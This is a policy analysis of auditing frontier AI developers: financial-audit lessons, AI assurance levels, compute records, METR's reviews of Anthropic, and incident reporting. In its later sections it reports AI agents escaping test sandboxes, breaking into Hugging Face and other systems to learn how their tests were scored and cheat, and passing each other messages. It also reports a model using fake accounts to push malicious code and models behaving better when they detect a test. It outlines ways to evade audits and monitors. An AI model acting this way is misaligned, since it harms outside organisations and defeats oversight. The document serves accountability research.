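The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, found faults in 5% of the audits it inspected at Deloitte, 5% at EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The rates at two smaller rivals, BDO and Grant Thornton, were 34% and 33%. The PCAOB also inspects audits of brokerage firms, and found faults in 66% of those it selected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

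The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the audit industry's association, cautions that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. Inspectors favor risky audits, so 23% probably overstates the rate for audits in general. Still, these firms knew that inspectors might check their work, and their profession has more than a century of practice, so a new profession of AI auditors would probably do worse at first.

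The improvement may not be entirely real. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives the Big Four's rate as 12% in 2020 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, so 8% is a steep drop. George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, questions the improvement in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. EY's rate then fell from 28% to 5% in one year, and Kramer puts the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 6,000.

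Kramer suspects that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, though he admits this is speculation. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB's chairman says the board is working to identify the causes. Luck is unlikely by Kramer's calculation, but the inspectors could also have chosen less risky audits than the year before. Outsiders can't determine which explanation is right because the law keeps the inspectors' draft findings confidential.

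Other signs suggest that the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, is becoming more lenient. Its disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and penalties halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a proposal to drop a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control. Worldwide, inspectors found at least one problem in 35% of the audits they reviewed, up from 26% in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

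Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would let several governments appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government could control it. The PCAOB's recent troubles make that a sensible precaution. The AI body could also publish how many draft findings its board removed and why.

### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

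Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels in place of the two levels used in financial assurance. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026. For levels 3 and 4, they assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Compute records | Ready |
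|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | None, so the auditor relies on the company's word | Already |
| 2: moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Allocation records | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Compute accounting, with cryptographic proof of where the records came from | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 |

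At level 1, the auditor tests one AI system from outside, sending it requests and studying the answers. The company provides several versions of the model, lets the auditor switch off some safety filters, and supplies an organization chart and written statements about training. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, tries some attacks on the safeguards and interviews a few key staff. The auditor might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could miss abilities that take skill to bring out, differences between the company's documents and its practice, undisclosed training runs, and anything the company deliberately hides.

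Level 2 is the first level to include compute records, which show how the company allocated its chips. The auditor also gets a partial view of the models' inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, safety cases, and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditor uses this access to repeat some of the company's own tests, look for signs that a model underperforms on purpose, and check that the audited model is the one customers use. The auditor might conclude that the company's test results were reproducible and that the company followed its release procedure.

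An auditor with allocation records could notice a project that has thousands of chips but no safety case. But the company wrote the records, so it could list a secret project under another project's name. Brundage and colleagues accept that a level 2 audit can't detect undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud, or problems in parts of the company that the auditor didn't sample.

Auditors at level 3 stay for years and may examine any system, document or decision. They have full access to the models and training data, monitor computing use automatically, and review major decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the company has to pay them. They could conclude from compute accounting, for example, that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed threshold.

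That is close to the main claim of the data center safety case, and uncertainty about utilization weakens both in the same way. Even a complete level 3 audit could fail if the company tampered with the monitoring equipment, several parties colluded, or someone altered the chips before delivery.

Level 4 is for situations where the auditor must assume that a well-funded company or government is trying to cheat, such as a treaty between the United States and China. Logs throughout the company's computing infrastructure are tamper-evident, and chips attest to what they are running. Several independent teams make short-notice and unannounced inspections and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Employees who report unaccounted-for compute earn rewards. Auditors could confirm that the company had kept to agreed limits on retraining models for dangerous tasks, even allowing for attempts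 at evasion. They could still miss a completely new method of cheating or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their estimate for level 4 looks low. Enron's audit alone cost $25 million, and it involved no chip testing or continuous monitoring. But even ten times that amount would be less than 1% of the cost of Stargate Abilene.

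### Progress since January 2026

Level 1 audits existed before the paper came out. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first. METR is a nonprofit evaluation group, and the next section covers its later reviews. The paper's date for level 2 depended on companies and auditors agreeing on standard methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous AI audit. At most, then, parts of level 2 are in place, and a company cannot order a level 2 audit as a service.

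Reaching Level 3 by early 2027 now looks unrealistic, because it requires compute accounting that a company can't easily falsify, and the tamper-resistant monitoring needed for that doesn't exist yet. Outside evaluators' access may improve sooner. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies to verify a slowdown in AI development. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

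Critics told Krywko that evaluators who share an office with employees may become too friendly to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic could also redact sensitive material, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Edwards still expects political and commercial interests to influence the redactions.

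American regulators already embed inspectors in nuclear plants and the largest banks, so the risk of capture doesn't rule out embedding evaluators in AI companies. Financial auditors in the United States must replace the partner in charge of a public company's audit every five years, and AI companies could rotate embedded evaluators more often. An outside body could decide disputes about redactions, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

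Testing the models has also become harder. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko writes that the effects were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to be AI company employees. Auditors who test a model only from outside could therefore overestimate how well it treats ordinary users. Compute audits avoid this problem because a chip's power use doesn't depend on who the user appears to be.

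### Abstraction errors

An audit can be right about one system and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Suppose an auditor spends three months at the example site, finds every chip, replays hundreds of jobs and correctly concludes that no training run above 10²⁵ FLOP took place there. Meanwhile, the company rents 5,000 chips from a cloud provider in another state and trains a riskier model in two months. Newspapers report that the company passed its audit. This is the portfolio blindness described earlier, and Brundage and colleagues list three other ways in which abstraction errors arise. At a data center, they might look like this:

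- **Configuration drift.** The auditor tests servers that have attestation turned on. A month later, a software update turns it off in half the halls, and the audit report no longer describes the site.
- **Safe parts, unsafe assembly.** The log correctly records every job that the scheduling software starts. The maintenance tool also works as intended, but technicians can use it to start jobs without the scheduler. Each passes its own test, and together they allow unlogged work.
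- **The wrong boundary.** Guards, cameras and network taps protect the halls where the chips are, while a copy of the model sits on a poorly protected backup server across town.

Financial auditors deal with part of this problem through consolidated accounts, in which a company has to include the subsidiaries it controls. Enron designed its partnerships to fall just outside that rule. An AI developer could prepare consolidated compute accounts covering every chip it owns, rents or uses through a partner. The rule would have to depend on who benefits from the computing as well as who owns the chips. Otherwise, a developer could put a secret project in a separate company.

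Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company and to list in their report the assumptions that connect what they examined to the company's overall risk. At the example site, one assumption would be that the developer did no training elsewhere. Readers would then see how much of the conclusion depended on unchecked assumptions.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee for the current audit is the same whatever it finds. Other fields limit this by treating a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's income. This threshold would be hard to apply to auditors of leading AI developers, because there are so few developers. A specialist firm with five equal clients would get 20% of its income from each.

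Brundage and colleagues discuss several other funding sources but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about how well they work. They wanted progress toward an alternative by the end of 2026.

Insurers have a financial interest in measuring risk accurately, but they care mainly about losses they would have to cover, and a hidden training run may never lead to a claim. Some insurers already exclude harm caused by AI from their policies. Businesses that rely on AI in high-stakes fields could pay instead, but they are likely to care more about whether the product works than about what else its developer is training.

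A regulator could collect fees from the industry and pay the auditors from a common fund, which seems the best option for data centers. The PCAOB relies on a similar compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, and its budget for 2027 is $350 million (Umesh, 2026). At Stargate Abilene, an annual fee of $5 per H100 of computing capacity would raise about $5.1 million. That would probably cover a level 3 audit, if the estimate of several million dollars is right.

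A levy removes the company's control over audit funding, but the government still has control. The PCAOB's inspectors don't depend on the firms they inspect for their salaries, yet the SEC could still cut their budget. The regulator would also have to choose the auditor, because if the company could still pick from a list, auditors would have nearly as much reason to please it as before.

### Whether audits reward paperwork

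Companies may respond to audits by improving their documents rather than their safety. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticized financial auditors for following procedures so mechanically that they could miss larger problems. The Nimrod safety case had the same fault. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than an auditor with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

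To guard against this danger, Brundage and colleagues would fix the goals of an audit but let auditors choose their methods and widen the scope when they find something suspicious. They also want auditors to borrow from penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to attack its network as a criminal would. With the board's permission, a data center's auditor could have a trusted technician start an unlogged job and see whether anyone notices, a test that good paperwork wouldn't help the operator pass.

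Giving auditors more freedom lets companies look for a lenient one and makes it harder for readers to compare results. The oversight body could limit these problems by having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. If the two often disagreed, the standards would be too loose.

The objection seems strongest for claims about how a company makes decisions, where most of the evidence is documents and interviews. It is weaker for claims about compute, since an auditor can count chips, read meters and rerun jobs. But financial auditors can also count warehouse stock, and some still sign opinions without enough evidence.

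### Internal audit and SOC 2

Many large companies also have an internal audit department, which checks whether the company's own controls work. It reports to the board of directors as well as to the managers whose work it checks. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) suggest that a permanent chief audit executive could lead a mix of employees and outside specialists. The employees could handle the most sensitive secrets, which would reduce the risk of leaks.

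Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of a model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. System audits, which cover access controls, logging and monitoring, fit a data center best. Ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills they require, and their results stay valid longer than the results of model tests, which new attack techniques can quickly make obsolete. An internal auditor could compare the compute-use log with the chip inventory every week, while an outside auditor might come twice a year.

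Internal auditors sometimes find problems that outside auditors miss. In 2002, internal auditors at the American telecommunications company WorldCom uncovered $3.8 billion of false accounting that its outside auditor, again Arthur Andersen, had not reported. But internal auditors work for the company and their reports normally stay inside it, so Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to reassure outsiders.

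AI developers often publicize security credentials such as SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. For a SOC 2 report, an outside accountant examines a company's controls for protecting data and systems. The company can add other topics, such as privacy and service availability. One version of the report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a stronger one tests whether they worked over several months. ISO 27001 is a certificate that a company manages information security according to an international standard.

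SOC 2 checks help customers judge whether a cloud provider will keep their data safe. They could also support part of a compute audit, for instance by showing that only a few employees can change the log server's settings. But a data center with an excellent SOC 2 report could still be used to train a forbidden model, because the accountant checks who can get into the systems, not what the chips compute.

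## Outside reviews of evaluation commitments

Developers of the most capable AI models promise in published safety policies to test their models for dangerous abilities and behavior. Data center operators see little of the evidence that the developers have done so. Outside reviewers have begun to examine some of that evidence, mostly at companies that volunteered it.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, an outside reviewer examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the reviewer applies independent methods. Data center logs help mainly with confirmatory assessments.

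### Five things to confirm

A developer has kept its promise only if all five statements in this table are true.

| Statement | Developer's records | What data center logs add |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the test | Test plan, transcripts, scores | A job of the right size on the stated dates |
| It tested the model it deployed | Hash of the model, settings, safety filters | The same hash in the jobs that serve users |
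| It tried hard enough | Prompts, tools, attempts per task, staff time | An upper limit on the computing spent |
| It finished before the decision | Dated results, minutes of meetings | Dates of the test and of the model's first use |
| It acted on the result | The policy in force, the decision, later changes | Whether the model kept running, and for whom |

Suppose a developer reports that it tested a model's hacking skills on 1,000 tasks, with ten attempts at each and an average of 2 million tokens per attempt, or 20 billion tokens in total. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, that would take about 2,800 chip-hours. If the compute-use log records only 300 chip-hours for the job, the average attempt can't have exceeded 216,000 tokens, about a tenth of what the developer reported.

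The log can show in this way that a developer put in too little effort, but it can't confirm that the effort was good. A developer could spend all 2,800 chip-hours on badly written prompts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a model's successes set a lower bound on its abilities. Its failures are much weaker evidence of its limits, since someone with better tools might have gotten it to succeed. An auditor would therefore want to repeat some of the tasks with different prompts and tools.

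Tests also use far less computing than training. A test of 2,800 chip-hours uses about 0.0003% of a year's computing at the example site with 100,000 chips, so an auditor who checked random chips at random moments would almost never find it. The auditor has to start from the developer's account of the test and look up the matching log entry. If there is no matching entry, the developer may have run the test on another cloud.

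A complete list of test jobs would make it harder to run a test five times and report only the best result. It could also help an honest company find its own records. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for the evaluation group METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

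A matching hash shows that the developer tested and deployed the same model, but the software around the model may differ. Evaluators often switch off safety filters to measure what a model can do without them, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Auditors therefore need a record of the filters and tools used in both the test and the deployed product. The institute describes an independent evaluation in its guidance as a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, so a later update can make the result out of date.

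The order of events is easier to establish. If the operator sends hashes of its log to an auditor every hour, nobody can backdate a test. But the auditor also has to know which decision the test was supposed to precede. A log might record a test in early March and the first customer requests on March 20, while the developer's own staff had been using the model since January. If the developer had promised to test the model before internal use, the test came too late.

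To judge whether the developer acted on the result, the auditor also needs the version of the policy that applied at the time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes new thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic's latest policy drops a commitment to slow down or stop if the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Companies need some room to correct a bad threshold, but an auditor can't enforce a promise that the developer may rewrite after seeing the test results.

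### METR's review of Anthropic

The August risk report covers Anthropic's models as of July 15, 2026. One section deals with misalignment, in which a model has aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, up from very low in February. The section resembles a safety case, with eight numbered claims. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all settings is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment.

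On October 20, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". METR had more to work with for its first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave it drafts with and without redactions, written answers to questions, and interviews with staff.

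The internal version still contained evidence that the public couldn't see. Anthropic withheld details of some weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search engines and training data (ai.rud.is, 2026). This is sensible because a model could learn from such details how to avoid the monitoring. But the withheld examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

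The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and on Anthropic's efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

METR could agree with the rating without accepting most of the argument for it, because a model that lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe poses little risk of one, whatever its aims. But this reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. METR's review appeared 97 days after the report's cutoff date, too late to inform decisions about releasing or using the models it covered.

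An earlier review reached a similar verdict on a different risk. In February, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed in May, partly because of its own tests of the model, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey small enough for one answer to matter. Compute-use logs would not have revealed this error.

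Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither. It gave METR feedback on a draft, which Jurkovic and colleagues say led to minor wording changes, some clarification and an improvement in method, but didn't change their conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for permitting such criticism. But readers can't know how it would have responded to a less favorable review, and its power to veto gives a reviewer a reason to be careful.

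### When a model recognizes a test

Even a test that meets all five conditions can mislead if the model detects the test and behaves differently, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. The model might hide an ability, or avoid misbehavior that it would show during real work.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it believes are real, and never in tasks it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 99% of tests, it will misbehave in one test in 10,000. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests then has a 90% chance of seeing no misbehavior, although the model would misbehave about 10,000 times in a million real tasks. With 30,000 tests, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing misbehavior at least once, but more testing wouldn't help if the model recognized every test.

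METR (2026) warned in a March review that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic lists the same problem among the limitations of its August report. The problem also affects METR's reason for agreeing that the risk was low, because estimates of what a model can't do depend on the model performing as well as it can.

A disagreement over the UK AI Security Institute's tests shows how hard it is to interpret good results. The institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos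 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in later tests, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. The results support releasing the newer models if the cause was training, but if it was awareness, they are weak evidence of how the models will behave in use.

Evaluators can look for signs of awareness in a model's written reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to the unedited reasoning of their most capable internal models. This evidence is less reliable if a developer grades the reasoning during training, because the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report disclosed that reasoning was extensively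 exposed to such grading.

Evaluators could also examine the calculations inside the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes doing this on protected hardware, with software that gives the evaluator useful signals but never the model's weights. A third approach is to search real jobs for misbehavior, which evaluators could do if a data center already keeps random samples of jobs for an auditor to replay. The model would have no staged test to recognize, though customers might object to outsiders reading their requests.

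### Decisions to hold back a model

When a developer slows down or holds back a model for safety reasons, outsiders usually learn of it from the developer. Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. Suppose a developer goes further and shelves a model a month before its planned release, saying it failed its alignment tests, and later releases a different one.

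This would look like an evaluation commitment working as intended. Delaying a flagship product is expensive, which makes the account more believable than a statement that all is well. But to confirm that the developer had fixed the problem rather than changed the standard, an outsider would need the standard set before the tests, the full results, and the equivalent results for the later model.

A compute-use log could partly resolve this by showing whether the shelved model ever served customers and whether the developer's staff kept using it after the decision. The log could also list other models that went through the same tests. Outsiders who rely on the press see an unrepresentative selection of decisions, because the press reports when a model is shelved but probably not when one barely passes.

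### The terms of voluntary access

METR also worked with OpenAI to test the company's internal monitoring, and the exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). METR's access at both companies depends on their consent. US government testing has had the same weakness. The Next Web points out that a company that discovers a dangerous ability in its model could legally decline to submit the model for testing.

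Anthropic has since offered METR much more than it did for the October review. On October 15 it announced that six METR staff members had begun receiving nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to Kanehiro Akinai (2026), who covered the terms for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

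The first results came on November 5 in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by July. Evaluation commitments need findings of this kind because crossing the threshold is meant to trigger action.

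A companion study looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The lightweight October review appeared uncensored, but the companion study, which had far deeper access, was published without much of its supporting evidence.

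A British parliamentary committee asked about these redactions. In a December 4 letter, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report because the information could help other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Critics had raised doubts before the November reports. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an October article for the law and policy site Just Security, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) objects in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that safety claims still depend on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose.

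AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, sets out conditions for credible access. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for companies to admit several evaluation groups and let them publish their disagreements. The veto in METR's October review breaks the condition on editorial control. The newer terms come closer to meeting it, but heavy redaction can still prevent readers from judging the evidence for themselves.

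Cotra's more basic concern is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make structured, falsifiable claims. It is also hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence so that researchers can develop standards instead of relying on an evaluator's private judgment.

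Voluntary access has still given outsiders information they would otherwise lack. It exposed the miscounted survey answer, the missing test transcripts and the disagreement over the warning threshold. It also lets companies and evaluators try out terms before any law fixes them, as Anthropic did when it moved within a month from a review with a veto to one without. These are good reasons to continue voluntary access, though a company can withdraw it just when its tests start to look bad.

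METR could reduce the secrecy with little effort by publishing a hash of each unredacted report. If a regulator or court later gained the right to read the report, it could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the text since METR signed it.

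## Incident reporting in aviation, nuclear power and AI

Outsiders cannot easily check an operator's claim that it reports every serious incident, because they have no list of incidents to compare with the reports. Nuclear power and aviation have dealt with this problem for decades. American nuclear plants must report certain events by a deadline, while pilots and other aviation workers can report near misses confidentially.

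### Mandatory reports from nuclear plants

The company that runs a US nuclear power plant has to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, about any event on a fixed list. More urgent events have shorter deadlines. These examples come from the rules in force in 2025:

| Deadline | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency |
| 4 hours | Protective equipment unexpectedly shuts down a running reactor |
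| 8 hours | A fault could have stopped a safety system from doing its job |
| 60 days | Written report on most serious events and on breaches of the plant's operating limits |

Nuclear plants must report many problems even if they cause no harm. If engineers discover that a plant's emergency pumps would have failed, the company must report it even if nobody needed them. In the written report, the company explains the cause, the possible consequences, what it has fixed and whether anything similar has happened before. The NRC publishes these reports, so other plants can look for the same fault.

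Under the NRC's guidance on the 60-day report, the 60 days run from the day a technician notices a problem, even if an engineer or supervisor doesn't review it until later.

US nuclear plants filed more than 2,000 written reports a year with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the mid-1980s, but only a few hundred a year recently, or a handful per reactor. Much of the decline is probably due to fewer breakdowns, though the NRC also narrowed some of the criteria for reporting and some plants closed. Each plant keeps an internal record of thousands of smaller problems a year, which the NRC inspectors who work full time at the site can read.

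Those internal records matter because companies don't always report what they know. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the pressure. Two years earlier, an employee had attached photographs of rust-colored deposits on the lid to an internal problem report. The company later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the lid, and agreed to pay $28 million.

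### Confidential reports in aviation

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

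The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which started in 1976, shares safety warnings between companies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds it, but NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licenses. NASA removes identifying details before it analyzes a report, and sends alerts to people who can fix the hazard.

People who file reports also get some protection from punishment. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it won't fine or suspend a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

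The system receives about 100,000 reports in a typical year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Many reports describe minor mistakes, and several people may report the same event, so the total is not a count of dangerous events. A high total can be a good sign, because it depends on people's willingness to report as well as on how much goes wrong.

Suppose Site A has 200 incidents in a year and its staff report 10% of them, while Site B has 50 and its staff report 90%. Site A files 20 reports and Site B files 45, even though Site A had four times as many incidents. A regulator who penalized high counts would punish the safer site and discourage its staff from reporting. The severity of the reported events is more informative. A site that reports many small problems and few large ones is probably catching problems early, whereas one that reports only disasters probably isn't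 reporting much of what happens.

### How AI agents left their tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, had broken into other organizations' systems. The companies had been testing how well their models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and the agents were supposed to stay inside isolated test environments.

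OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first signs to training runs in May, when agents started leaving one another messages and reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. On July 4, the agents' activity caused an outage in a shared software service, and the security team opened an incident the next day. The leaders handling it did not know about the messages or understand their significance. They fixed the faults they knew of, and the tests resumed.

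Within days, agents had entered systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said the company had told law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI got a security alert on July 19 and linked it to the intrusion a day later.

Anthropic began checking its own tests because of OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it found three intrusions in two days, the earliest from April. The two affected organizations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. In the most serious case, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

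| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First warning signs or intrusion | May 12–26, during training | April |
| Outside systems entered | From July 9 | From April |
| Detection | July 19, linked to Hugging Face on July 20 | July 23–24 |
| Public disclosure | July 21 | July 30 |
| Outside inquiry | Published August 26 | In discussion with METR by July 30 |

OpenAI disclosed the intrusion quickly, a day after making the connection, but eight weeks had passed since agents first reached the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. As at United Airlines in 1974, the people who knew about the problem did not tell everyone who needed to know.

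The two companies may not be unusual. Meta disclosed a similar breakout days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had also delayed disclosing another incident. Silence from other developers could mean that they had no such incidents, didn't look for them, or chose not to disclose them.

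### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI invited METR to investigate the agents' behavior. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how their test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

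METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run AI models, as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire level 1 audit would cost. The three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to study, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

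The credits are a smaller conflict of interest than a fee that depends on the findings, although OpenAI could have limited the inquiry by supplying fewer of them. The restrictions on the inquiry's scope matter more. OpenAI limited the period to June 26–July 13, and METR looked mostly at the last week. The inquiry did not cover the earlier training incidents, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. An inquiry into incident reporting would have to start with whether OpenAI acted appropriately on what it knew and when, but Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, notes that the investigators agreed not to examine this.

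OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This worry influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. A regulator with the power to demand records would have less reason to worry about this.

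METR wants companies to systematically log incidents in which AI agents misbehave and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other such cases at the major AI companies.

### Whether the law required a report

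California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois use the same definition in laws that take effect in January 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The Hugging Face intrusion hurt nobody, so only the fourth could apply. It has three main elements:

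- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring;
- this happened outside an evaluation designed to produce that behavior;
- the way it happened demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

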